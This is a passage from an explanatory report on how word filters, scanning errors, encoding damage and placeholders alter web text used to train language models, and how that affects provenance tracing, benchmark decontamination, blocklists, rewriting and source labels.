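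To look for the source of the phrases, the study compared the number of correct answers with the number of search hits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The two tended to rise together, with a Spearman correlation of 0.448, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. This moderate correlation doesn't show that OpenAI took the phrases from GitHub, since a phrase that is common there may be common everywhere. Some of the matching projects were spam, but others contained lists of words for moderators to block, so a model trained on GitHub data could have learned an adult site's phrase from either.

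### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Damaged text can also teach a model a false term. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but doesn't exist. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist flagged it in a published paper in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, one of the three people who coined the term "tortured phrases", then suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" is directly opposite "electron microscopy". Software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

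*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy" to errors in scans of two papers from the 1950s, and adds a second origin in Farsi. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. The phrase appeared in English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so it can't have written them, and a translation error better explains them. Language models may have helped to spread the phrase later. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers that used it.

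Some of these papers were still treated as normal science after the complaint. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about one it had published on bacterial cellulose, the publisher defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although bacteria are not plants. Elsevier later issued a correction.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one passage, the 17 most likely completions from a version of GPT-3.5 were all the nonsense term. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the error.

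The researchers concluded that the models had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, they could make this connection only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3. The comparison between models is limited evidence for this conclusion, because GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2 and BERT and had other new sources. A larger model might have memorised a passage that a smaller one was also trained on but did not retain.

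The test also prompted the models with the opening of a damaged text. A model that completes it has probably memorised the damaged copy or something close to it, but may not treat the phrase as a real technique elsewhere. A fuller test would include a direct question about the term and a request to write the methods section of a new paper.

Nobody appears to have published a retest on models from 2026, so it is unknown whether they still make the error. Their training data may include many articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense. A model trained on those articles could explain the mistake when asked but still reproduce it when completing the old passage, which is another reason to run the tests separately.

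### Matching a model's words to its training text

With an open model, an analyst can search the training data for the words it produced. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool for this in *OLMoTrace*. It compares an answer from one of the open OLMo models with all of that model's training text, which for the largest comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It uses the infini-gram index and works as follows:

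1. Starting from each word of the answer, find the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data.
2. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.
3. Keep the runs that are least likely to occur by chance, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
4. Fetch up to ten documents for each run and rank them by how well they fit the question and answer.

For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, step 3 keeps 23 runs. The search took about 4.5 seconds.

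The tool estimates how likely a run is by multiplying each token's share of the training data. Ten tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 10⁻²⁰, while four tokens that each make up a millionth give 10⁻²⁴. The tool would keep the shorter run first because its product is smaller. It may not keep a signature string such as "clbuttic" if the tokenizer splits it into a few common pieces and the words around it don't match. Searching the index directly is safer for a known string.

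*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models, gives the example of an answer about Celine Dion in which one of the matching runs is "Born on March 30, 1968, in". Many biographies could contain those words, and the match doesn't show which of them the model learned from, or whether it needed any particular one. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of an answer.

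Altered text can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke the run of matching tokens. The tool did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a new name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind another method on a score that rewards ranking the true source near the top. A word filter would break matches in the same way. If a forum page has "darn" where the model writes "damn", the tool matches only the words on either side, and another page that shares those words may rank higher.

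A model can complete a long passage word for word even if the passage was not in its training data in that form. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

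The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-copies in the remaining text, some shared shorter stretches with it, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also deleted text that shared even short runs of tokens with the passages, the figure fell to about 1%.

A model that writes "clbuttic" might have learned it from a forum post, from an article about bad filters or from many near-copies of one joke. To test whether the forum post mattered, a researcher would have to remove it and retrain the model. If the word disappeared in repeated runs, the post was probably a cause. If it remained, the post wasn't necessary, although it might have been enough on its own.

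## Checking that evaluations are not distorted

Altered text can make scores misleading on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. A search for copies of test questions may miss an altered copy and leave it in the training data, which gives the model an unfair advantage. The test may also contain masked words or machine translations, so the score partly depends on how well a model handles them.

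### How a changed word can hide a copied question

Decontamination means removing test questions and their near copies from training data. Most developers search for n-grams that appear in both the training text and the test. *MiST* (2026), a report on language models for cybersecurity, describes a typical rule that drops any training sample sharing a single 13-gram with any benchmark.

Suppose a website has changed one word in 20 of a copied question, each independently of the others. The probability that a particular run of 13 words survives intact is

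0.95^13 ≈ 51%.

If the website has changed one word in ten, the probability is 0.9^13, or about 25%.

The search is more likely to catch a long question, because the question contains many runs and the rule needs only one of them. A 50-word question has 38 runs of 13 words. They overlap, so they aren't independent chances, but a short formula gives the exact result. Let p be the probability that a word is unchanged, and f(n) the probability that n words contain no intact run of 13. Then f(n) = 1 below 13 words, f(13) = 1 − p^13, and for longer questions

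f(n) = f(n − 1) − (1 − p) × p^13 × f(n − 14).

The term after the minus sign is the probability that the first intact run ends exactly at word n. The chance of catching the question is 1 − f(n):

| Words changed | 13-word question | 25-word question | 50-word question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 51% | 82% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 25% | 56% | 87% |
| 1 in 4 | 2% | 10% | 23% |

Real filters don't change words independently, so the position of a change matters too. If a filter changes only the tenth word of a 20-word question, it leaves intact runs of nine and ten words, so a search for 8-grams finds the question but a search for 13-grams misses it. Few exam questions contain swear words, so forum filters probably hide few copies from these searches. Article spinners and damaged symbols are more likely to hide them.

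Some developers do use shorter runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a search that starts from a shared run of eight tokens, extends the match as far as it can and scores the overlap, giving rare phrases more weight. The developers removed 88,625 documents, and 172,000 of the 197,149 matches in them were nearly exact. Altered copies may be rare, or the search may seldom find them. The developers state that the search will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

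Cleaning the text before the search stops some alterations from hiding a match but makes others more likely to hide one. The procedure in *MixtureVitae* (2025) standardises characters, converts everything to lower case and deletes common words such as "the" before it forms 13-grams. A lost capital letter then makes no difference. But if four words in ten are common, each 13-gram spans about 22 words of the original, and the words that remain are the ones a filter is far more likely to change, such as "damn". If one word in 20 has changed and none of the changes fall on common words, a given 13-gram survives 32% of the time, compared with 51% if common words are kept.

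A model can still learn from the copies that the search misses. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100-token passages into books, ten times each, and trained a model on the books. They measured how well the model's predictions separated these passages from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.87 for ten copies with four tokens replaced in each one after the first, and 0.59 for a single copy. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) summarises a later version of the research, which found that copies with 10% of their text changed kept 60–80% of the effect of exact ones.

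### Trying the search on altered questions

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two language models, contains the most detailed recent test of decontamination. The developers altered every question of a benchmark in 13 ways, at four strengths, and checked how many of the altered questions each detection method could still match to the original. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, n-gram overlap alone found 26.3% of the altered questions, comparing embeddings found 61.2%, and asking a language model to judge each pair found 87.5%. None of the three methods wrongly flagged any of 731 questions from a different benchmark.

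The table shows the share found by all three methods together, for the alterations closest to what websites do. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to characters | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Deleted words | 67.1% | 55.3% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |

Deleted words resemble the blanks a filter leaves, but the heaviest deletions often left too little text to identify the question, and a real filter would seldom remove that much. The method may also do worse on a full corpus than these figures suggest, because the judging model only checks pairs selected by the two methods that use less compute.

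*OpenThoughts* (2025) reports a better result from a similar trial. Its developers planted exact and altered test questions among original ones and tuned their search until it missed only 12 of 3,092. The search might still miss many more if a website altered the questions in a way the developers hadn't tried.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the Olmo 3 models for examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They then applied published decontamination methods to the pairs of training examples and test questions they found. A 13-gram rule removed 6.09% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, and 0.10% for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Many of these pairs share only the underlying problem, so the rule should do much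 better on a copy in which a forum has changed two words.

They also showed that training on leaked questions can raise scores on questions that did not leak. They trained three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded questions from one half of MuSR, a reasoning test. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained without the reworded questions. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score just by dropping the questions found in the corpus.

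### Translated copies

N-gram matching cannot detect translated test questions. An Arabic version of an English question usually shares only numbers, formulas and a few names with it, so the two have no run of 13 words in common. The Nemotron developers found Chinese versions of several MATH-500 benchmark problems in their training data. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. If so, leaked translations of test questions will matter more for stronger models.

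In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) deliberately leaked translated test questions into training data. They further trained four small open models on English practice questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test questions in Arabic. They then tested the models in English on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and XQuAD. In XQuAD, the model finds the answer in a passage that comes with the question, and the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

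| Test | Model | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| MMLU | Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| XQuAD | Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 45.5 | 27.2 | 11.4 |
| XQuAD | Qwen3 1.7B | 45.7 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| XQuAD | Llama 3.2 1B | 36.4 | 45.9 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
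| XQuAD | Gemma 3 1B | 36.4 | 48.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 |

English MMLU scores rose at every step for all four models, although Gemma began below the 25% expected from guessing. The XQuAD results were mixed, perhaps because the passage already contains the answer, so memorising the question helps less. The experiment's main weakness is that more leaked questions also meant more training, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Adding the same number of Arabic questions from outside the test would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the leak.

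Checks that used only English mostly missed the leak. One check shuffles the answer options and tests whether a model still gives an option's old position. Llama did this 64% of the time at 50% exposure, compared with 25% by chance, but the other models were mostly near or below chance. Another check looks for unusual confidence in the wording of the test questions. On MMLU, it did no better than chance for any model.

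Abbas and colleagues then measured how often a model chose the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Independent guessing would give about 6% agreement. Gemma's agreement rose from 27% without the leak to 85% at full exposure, while Mistral's rose only from 24% to 31%, even though Mistral gained the most on MMLU. High agreement by itself is weak evidence of a leak, because a model that knows the subject or always picks "A" will also answer consistently.

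A leak in one pair of languages can also affect other pairs. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on FLORES-200, a translation test that contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. One is Bloomz, whose makers list FLORES among its training data, and the other is Llama 3.1, which has no reported exposure to it. The models were tested on translation between 15 languages and scored with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 when translating into eight of the languages, including Tamil. On two other collections, it scored close to zero from English into Tamil, so it had evidently memorised the Tamil sentences in FLORES without learning to translate into Tamil.

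To test the cause, Tan and colleagues trained Llama on FLORES sentences paired between English and ten other languages until it had memorised them. They then tested it on language pairs it had not been trained on, such as French to Tamil. BLEU rose for most of these pairs, by up to 16 points, but not for translations into Vietnamese or Swahili. COMET, which estimates how well a translation preserves the meaning, fell for every pair except those into Maori or Xhosa. The model was reproducing some reference sentences from memory and translating the rest less well.

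A translation plug-in that publishes an article in a dozen languages could leak a test sentence into many language pairs. To prevent this, developers would have to search the training data for both the English source and the reference translations in every language they test.

Changing the names in a sentence can help reveal memorised translations. When Tan and colleagues replaced all the names in the source sentences, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 BLEU points. But Llama also lost about 10, because the reference translations still had the old names and even a perfect translation would no longer match them. Only the difference between the two models' losses is evidence of memorisation.

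Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *CULTIVAR* by changing the references too. They adapted 200 FLORES sentences to new settings, using local names and places, and had 32 models translate both versions into English. Most models' scores changed by less than two BLEU points, but Aya Expanse 8B lost 8.9 points and Seed-X-PPO-7B lost 9.7. The output of these two models rarely contained words from the original references, so the models may have adapted to the style of FLORES without memorising its sentences.

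### Masked words in toxicity and dialect tests

Researchers often build toxicity tests from forum posts, some of which will have passed through a word filter. A detector's score then depends partly on how it handles masks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of toxic posts without masks and 60% of those with them. In a test of 300 toxic posts, it catches 240 (80%) if 100 of them contain masks, but 210 (70%) if 200 do. The same detector therefore scores ten points lower when more of the posts come from filtered forums.

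No one appears to have published toxicity scores for the same posts with and without a forum's masks. The closest evidence is in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, where heavier disguise made misinformation harder to detect. Asterisks could instead raise toxicity scores, because a detector may learn to associate them with insults and flag harmless text such as "holy \*\*\*\*, what a goal" or even "cl\*\*\*ic". A fair comparison therefore needs harmless posts as well as toxic ones.

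It also needs labels from people who read the original posts. Someone who reads "you \*\*\*\*" has to guess the word, so their label depends on the mask. The evaluator can make the altered versions the same way as in the paired-corpus experiment, but only after people have labelled the originals. Masks and mild replacements need separate copies, because a detector might handle one kind of change and not the other.

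Masks can also make a model's own writing look safer than it is. If a test counts swear words in the output, a model that learned to write "\*\*\*\*" scores better than one that spells the words out, even if both are equally hostile. Evaluators can check for this by replacing each mask with a likely word and scoring the output again.

Dialect tests have a similar weakness because a filter designed for one country's usage may damage text from another. In British English, "pissed" usually means drunk. An American forum's filter may turn "he came home pissed" into "he came home \*\*\*\*\*\*" but leave "he came home drunk" intact. If a test built from that forum asks what each sentence means, the model will seem worse at British English because the British sentence has lost its key word.

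### Tests translated by machine

Many tests in smaller languages are translations from English. A machine-translated test can give higher scores to models that write like a translation program, especially if it scores answers by their overlap with a reference. If the reference is "He exercises the profession of baker", a model that writes "He exercises the profession of a baker" matches all six words. A model that writes "He works as a baker" matches only two, although its sentence is better. A multiple-choice test avoids this problem, but a model trained on translated text may still have an advantage in interpreting awkwardly translated questions.

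The evidence for this effect is indirect. In the experiment by Idahl and colleagues, the models trained on translations lost their lead on tests written by Norwegians, but those tests differed from the standard tests in both subject matter and wording.

The *CULTIVAR* results show how much subject matter can affect a score. When Chen and colleagues gave Chinese sentences American settings, models translating them into English scored an average of 0.9 BLEU points higher than on the originals. The score fell by 1.5 points with settings in China and by 4.3 with settings in Singapore. A model may therefore do worse on a locally written test because it knows less about the place, even if it handles natural wording well.

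To isolate the effect of the wording, an evaluator can take English questions that a machine has translated and have professionals translate them too. Both versions then go to two models, one trained mostly on translated text and one on local text. Suppose the first model scores 70% on the machine version and 64% on the human version, while the second scores 66% on both. The drop in only the first model's score suggests that the machine version favours that model. If both models had lost six points, the more likely explanation would be that the human version is harder.

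### A checklist of paired tests

A small gap between two versions of a test may be due to chance. Because both versions contain the same items, the evaluator can look only at the items whose results changed. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 posts, once with masks and once without. It gets 40 right only without masks and 20 right only with them, so its accuracy is two percentage points higher without masks. The standard error of this gap is roughly √(40 + 20) / 1,000, or 0.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

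| What to compare | What a gap suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and altered copies of test questions, planted in a sample of the corpus before decontamination | The search misses this kind of alteration | The alteration was so heavy that the question is no longer recognisable |
| Test questions with the original names and with new ones, with the reference answers changed to match | The model has memorised the test or adapted to its style, if it drops much more than other models do | The new names are rarer or harder to translate |
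| Gains on the suspect benchmark and on a similar one that is unlikely to have leaked | Leaked questions, if only the suspect benchmark improves | The second benchmark is too hard to show a gain, as when the model scores near chance on it |
| Agreement between answers in several languages, before and after training on a suspect source | A translated leak, if agreement rises sharply | The model has learned the subject, or always picks the same letter |
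| The same labelled posts with and without masks | The toxicity score partly measures how the detector handles masks | The masks removed information that a person would need too |
| A model's output with its masks and with likely words restored | The model looks safer because it masks its swearing | The restored words are wrong guesses |
| Machine and professional translations of the same questions, given to two differently trained models | The test favours translated-sounding language, if the gap differs between the models | Translation errors changed the correct answer to some questions |

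## Choosing whether to repair, remove, label or keep altered text

Analysts can repair altered text, remove it, label it so that the model learns where it came from, or keep it as it is. The right choice can differ even within one forum, where it may be worth correcting "clbuttic" but not the asterisks around it.

### Repairing single words

Suppose "butt" appears 1,000 times on a forum, and a filter substituted it for "ass" in 900 of those cases. Changing every "butt" back to "ass" corrects 900 words and creates 100 errors, such as "cigarette ass". Repairing only strings that aren't real words, such as "clbuttic", creates almost no errors, because "clbuttic" should become "classic" everywhere except on pages that discuss faulty filters.

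The full reversal still leaves fewer wrong words than before, 100 instead of 900, but the errors may not be equally bad. Let q be the share of instances that came from the filter, b the benefit of a correct repair and c the harm of a false one. Reversing everything is worthwhile if

q × b > (1 − q) × c.

With q = 0.9, the reversal is not worthwhile if a false repair does more than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. That is quite possible here, because a correct repair gains little when "butt" and "ass" mean much the same and both are common on other sites, while a false repair can produce nonsense such as "cigarette ass".

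A list of exceptions reduces the errors that repair introduces. If phrases such as "cigarette butt" and "butt joint" account for 80 of the 100 genuine uses, leaving them unchanged cuts the new errors to 20. Dates can help too. If the filter ran when members saved their posts, and the administrator added the rule in March 2009, "butt" in an older post is original unless somebody edited the post after that.

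The word behind a mask can only be guessed, because several words can produce the same asterisks. In the earlier example of "holy \*\*\*\*", the candidates had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Always choosing the most likely word would be right 60% of the time, but the other two phrases would never appear in the forum's restored text. Drawing words at random with those probabilities would preserve the mix, but it would be right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. Either way, a wrong guess leaves an error with no sign that the text was altered. Filling in a mask makes sense mainly when the surviving letters leave only one candidate, as in "m\*\*\*\*cript".

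### Repairing encoding damage

Text that software has read with the wrong character set is often easy to repair, because running the mistake backwards recovers the original bytes. In Python, this takes one line:

```
def undo(s):
    return s.encode("latin-1").decode("utf-8")
```

The function turns "cafÃ©" into "café". Text damaged several times needs the same number of repairs. False repairs are rare because undamaged text with accents usually makes the function fail. In "café", for example, the last byte is E9, which UTF-8 allows only at the start of a longer sequence, so the function reports an error and the word can be left unchanged.

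The method stops working if software has deleted the invisible control characters. Without them, both "é" and "©" become "ÃÂ©" after two rounds of damage, so the original again has to be guessed. The letters "caf" in front make the guess easy, but a single symbol in a table may have no such context. Some programs also use Windows-1252, which is similar to Latin-1, so a repair tool has to try both. The Python library ftfy automates these attempts. If a run of thousands of "ÃÂ" began as one apostrophe, it is enough to replace the run with an apostrophe or delete it.

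### Having a language model rewrite the page

A language model can also rewrite whole pages. Developers do this mainly to get more useful training text from the web, but it can repair some damage too. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes such rewrites as a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports some of the largest gains from rewriting. Its method turns web pages into question-and-answer pairs, changes their style or conveys their information in fewer words. Models trained on 60% ordinary web text and 40% rewritten text scored an average of 6.7 to 7.3 percentage points higher across 14 tests than models trained on the web text alone. But the rewritten pages came from a selected, higher-quality collection, so rewriting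 may not account for the whole gain.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) separated these effects better. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half original pages and half rewrites of pages from the same collection.

| Training text | Average score on 12 tests |
|---|---|
| High-quality FineWeb pages only | 11.8 |
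| DCLM, the best unrewritten corpus they tested | 13.8 |
| FineWeb pages and Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.1 |
| FineWeb pages and rewrites as tables | 14.8 |
| FineWeb pages and rewrites as maths problems | 15.3 |

Plain restyling helped, but not enough to beat a better web corpus. Changing the format helped more. For most prompts, a rewriting model with one billion parameters worked about as well as one with 27 billion. Rewrites worked best when mixed with original pages. For tutorial rewrites, the score was 14.3 with original pages and 12.3 without.

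Roberts and colleagues found that models of up to three billion parameters improved when they trained on versions of their own training data that a model of the same size had rewritten, so the gains from rewriting don't depend on copying knowledge from a stronger model.

Better test scores do not prove that the rewrites are accurate, though. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 maths problems from each of two rewriting models. One model wrote a problem and a solution every time, while the other completed only 68% of its solutions. The second model's output still produced better training results, apparently because it was more varied.

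A language model that rewrites text can invent content. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a small model turn 1,000 pages into questions and other formats. Before the model was trained with a reward for faithfulness, 57.0% of its outputs contained a wrong or unsupported answer. After this training, 96.1% of its outputs were faithful. Another language model judged the outputs, and it disagreed with a stronger model's labels about 5% of the time in a check, so the 96.1% figure could be off by a few points.

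*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025), an earlier method by the same researchers, rephrases pages without changing their format. It preserved 95% of a page's key points, and adding the rewrites to the training text raised average scores by a relative 3.7% to 14.5%. An older method, which simply prompted a model to write in the style of Wikipedia, lowered the score of the researchers' largest model.

Faithful rewriting is a poor way to undo a word filter, because a rewriter that isn't allowed to add anything to the page has to keep "Cbuttia". A less restricted rewriter might restore "Cassia", but it might also make up a different name. Rewriting is better suited to removing junk that plainly doesn't belong. In an example from Yu and Xiong (2026), the rewriter deletes a chemical name that scraping had inserted into a biology sentence. The *RePro* prompt includes an instruction to drop menus, advertising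 links and contact details, which would remove many of Cloudflare's placeholders. None of these studies appears to have measured what happens to masks or substituted words.

Rewriting can also do more damage than it repairs. If filters have altered one page in 1,000 and the rewriter adds a false statement to 4% of pages, rewriting 1,000 pages fixes at most one and damages 40. Processor time also varies widely between methods. Rephrasing 72 billion tokens took 727 hours with the *RePro* model, including the time to train it, and 63,360 hours with the method in *Recycling the Web* (2025), which has a 70-billion-parameter model reason about each page's purpose before rewriting it. Rare filter damage doesn't justify rewriting a corpus, though a developer who already plans to rewrite one may repair some of the damage in the process.

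### What a blocklist removes

Removing text avoids false repairs, but it can take a lot of unaltered text with it. C4's blocklist, which drops every page that contains a listed word, is the best-documented example. The list began as a way to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without this step, so its effect is easy to calculate:

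| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The blocklist removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages were more than three times as long as the remaining ones, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Forum threads are especially vulnerable, since one member's swear word removes everyone's posts.

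Much of what the list removed was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by wording, and the largely sexual groups held 31% of the pages. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures describe the language of the pages, not who wrote them. A statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialects, and it may be less accurate on web pages.

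In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested seven filters on Common Crawl pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people with origins in post-colonial countries or minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. The researchers removed single sentences, but C4's rule removes the whole page, so the loss would be greater under that rule.

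Another filter, a list of hateful terms, had "married to" among its five most common matches. Three classifiers for toxic language each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. Filters that select pages resembling Wikipedia or links shared on Reddit removed 11% to 45% of mentions, and affected men more. But the Wikipedia-based filter kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged, so a quality filter cannot replace a filter for harmful text.

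*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label three million pages from three collections. The model labelled 2.2% of Common Crawl pages as containing harmful sexual material, compared with 0.5% of C4 pages. For harmful hate and violence, the figures were 0.2% and 0.3%. C4's other filters may explain part of this difference, but the pattern is consistent with a word list made up largely of sexual words. The results also suggest that a word list removes few harmful pages written in ordinary language.

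### How a blocklist favours masked pages

C4's rule removes a page that contains the plain word "ass" but can keep one where forum software has changed it to "\*\*\*" or "butt". After filtering, the listed words should remain only where they have been masked, respelled or replaced. A model trained on this text could learn that people write "\*\*\*" where most of them wrote the word itself.

The blocklist could raise the share of C4's pages that contain a mask by a factor of at most 395 / 365, or 1.08, even if every such page survived. The effect on an individual listed word can be much larger, because the blocklist removes its plain form altogether. A corpus builder can limit this effect by adding novels or subtitles that have not gone through the same blocklist.

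This is an inference from the rule, and no one appears to have measured it. Testing it would be simple because both versions of C4 are public. An analyst could count the pages with masks in each version and check a sample by hand to separate masks that software inserted from those that authors typed. The share of masked pages should be higher in the version with the blocklist. If it isn't, masked pages probably contain other listed words often enough to be removed too.

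Removal makes more sense when the whole page is the problem. If a plug-in has translated an article into a dozen languages and the corpus already has the original, the translations add little, and deleting them removes nothing a person wrote. When only one sentence is damaged, removing that sentence loses less text than removing the page. In the Stockholm hospital records, deleting nearly 14% of sentences noticeably harmed performance on only one task.

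### Training with the page's address attached

A label lets a model see where a text came from, so that it can learn a website's habits without treating them as normal everywhere. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, describe a simple way to do this:

1. Put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document.
2. Train the model to predict the document but not the name.
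3. For the last 10% of training, leave the names out.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. On a difficult science test whose questions came without an address, a model trained with the last step scored 44.1%, and one trained without it scored 28.8%. The researchers ran each experiment once, but the method helped at four model sizes and with three corpora.

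The labels also gave some control over the output. The model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, compared with 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic output less likely. Gao and colleagues concluded from experiments with scrambled addresses that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Grouping by source suits text altered by word filters, because the filters also vary by site.

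In the earlier example, a mask had a probability of 20% after a neutral prompt because one context in five came from a forum that always used it. A model trained with source labels could learn to assign the mask a probability of 100% on that forum and 0% elsewhere. But the final, unlabelled phase trains the model on the overall mixture again, so a neutral prompt may still produce a mask. Labels would then help only when the prompt names an unfiltered source. No one seems to have tested this on filtered forums.

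How detailed a label is can affect whether it speeds up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full page addresses sped up training, while labels for quality or topic did not. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality labels do help if they are detailed enough. With either full addresses or detailed quality scores, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. A quality label with only three levels made no difference, and combining addresses with detailed scores gave no lasting extra benefit.

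An "altered" or "unaltered" flag would be even coarser, so it probably wouldn't speed up training. It might still help control the output, because in the earlier study topic and format labels didn't speed up training but did steer the model better than website names.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, where the researchers knew the hidden source of every text. Models trained with labels were worse at working out the source from a short prompt, though they did better with longer ones. A user who types one line into a chatbot gives the model little text from which to infer the source. Labeling pages by web address also can't mark a "medireview" that somebody pasted into an otherwise normal page.

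An analyst can also store labels beside the text without showing them to the model. If a label records that a page contains masks and which rule found them, each later user can decide whether to include the page.

### Personal data that corpus builders replace

Corpus builders create the same problem when they hide personal data, because they replace many different originals with a fixed string. Dolma replaces e-mail addresses with `|||EMAIL_ADDRESS|||`, phone numbers with `|||PHONE_NUMBER|||` and IP addresses with `|||IP_ADDRESS|||`. FineWeb replaces e-mail addresses with `email@example.com` or `firstname.lastname@example.org`, and public IP addresses with one of a few fixed addresses, such as `22.214.171.124`.

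Dolma's markers are easy to see, and nobody would type them by accident. FineWeb's replacements look like ordinary text, and because manuals often use email@example.com as an example, a reader can't tell which instances were there originally. However, a sentence with a realistic address reads naturally, and a model that repeats email@example.com gives out an address that belongs to no one, because example.com is reserved for documentation. FineWeb's fixed IP addresses are less safe because they are ordinary public addresses that somebody may use.

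These searches also produce false matches. Elazar and colleagues found that most matches for their e-mail pattern in the Pile were not real addresses, so replacing every match would have overwritten more ordinary strings than addresses. A four-part version number such as 5.1.2.4 has the same form as an IP address, so careless replacement could break installation instructions.

Restoring personal data would defeat the purpose of hiding it, so the right repair for Cloudflare's placeholder depends on the string decoded from the HTML. If the string is an e-mail address, the builder can replace the placeholder with the corpus's usual marker. If it is the name and version of a software package, the builder can restore it and make the command work again. A developer who mixes several corpora should also convert their markers to one form, or the model will learn three or four ways to write a missing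 address. The developer can leave the marker in the text without training the model to write it, as in the token-level filtering experiments.

### When to leave the text alone

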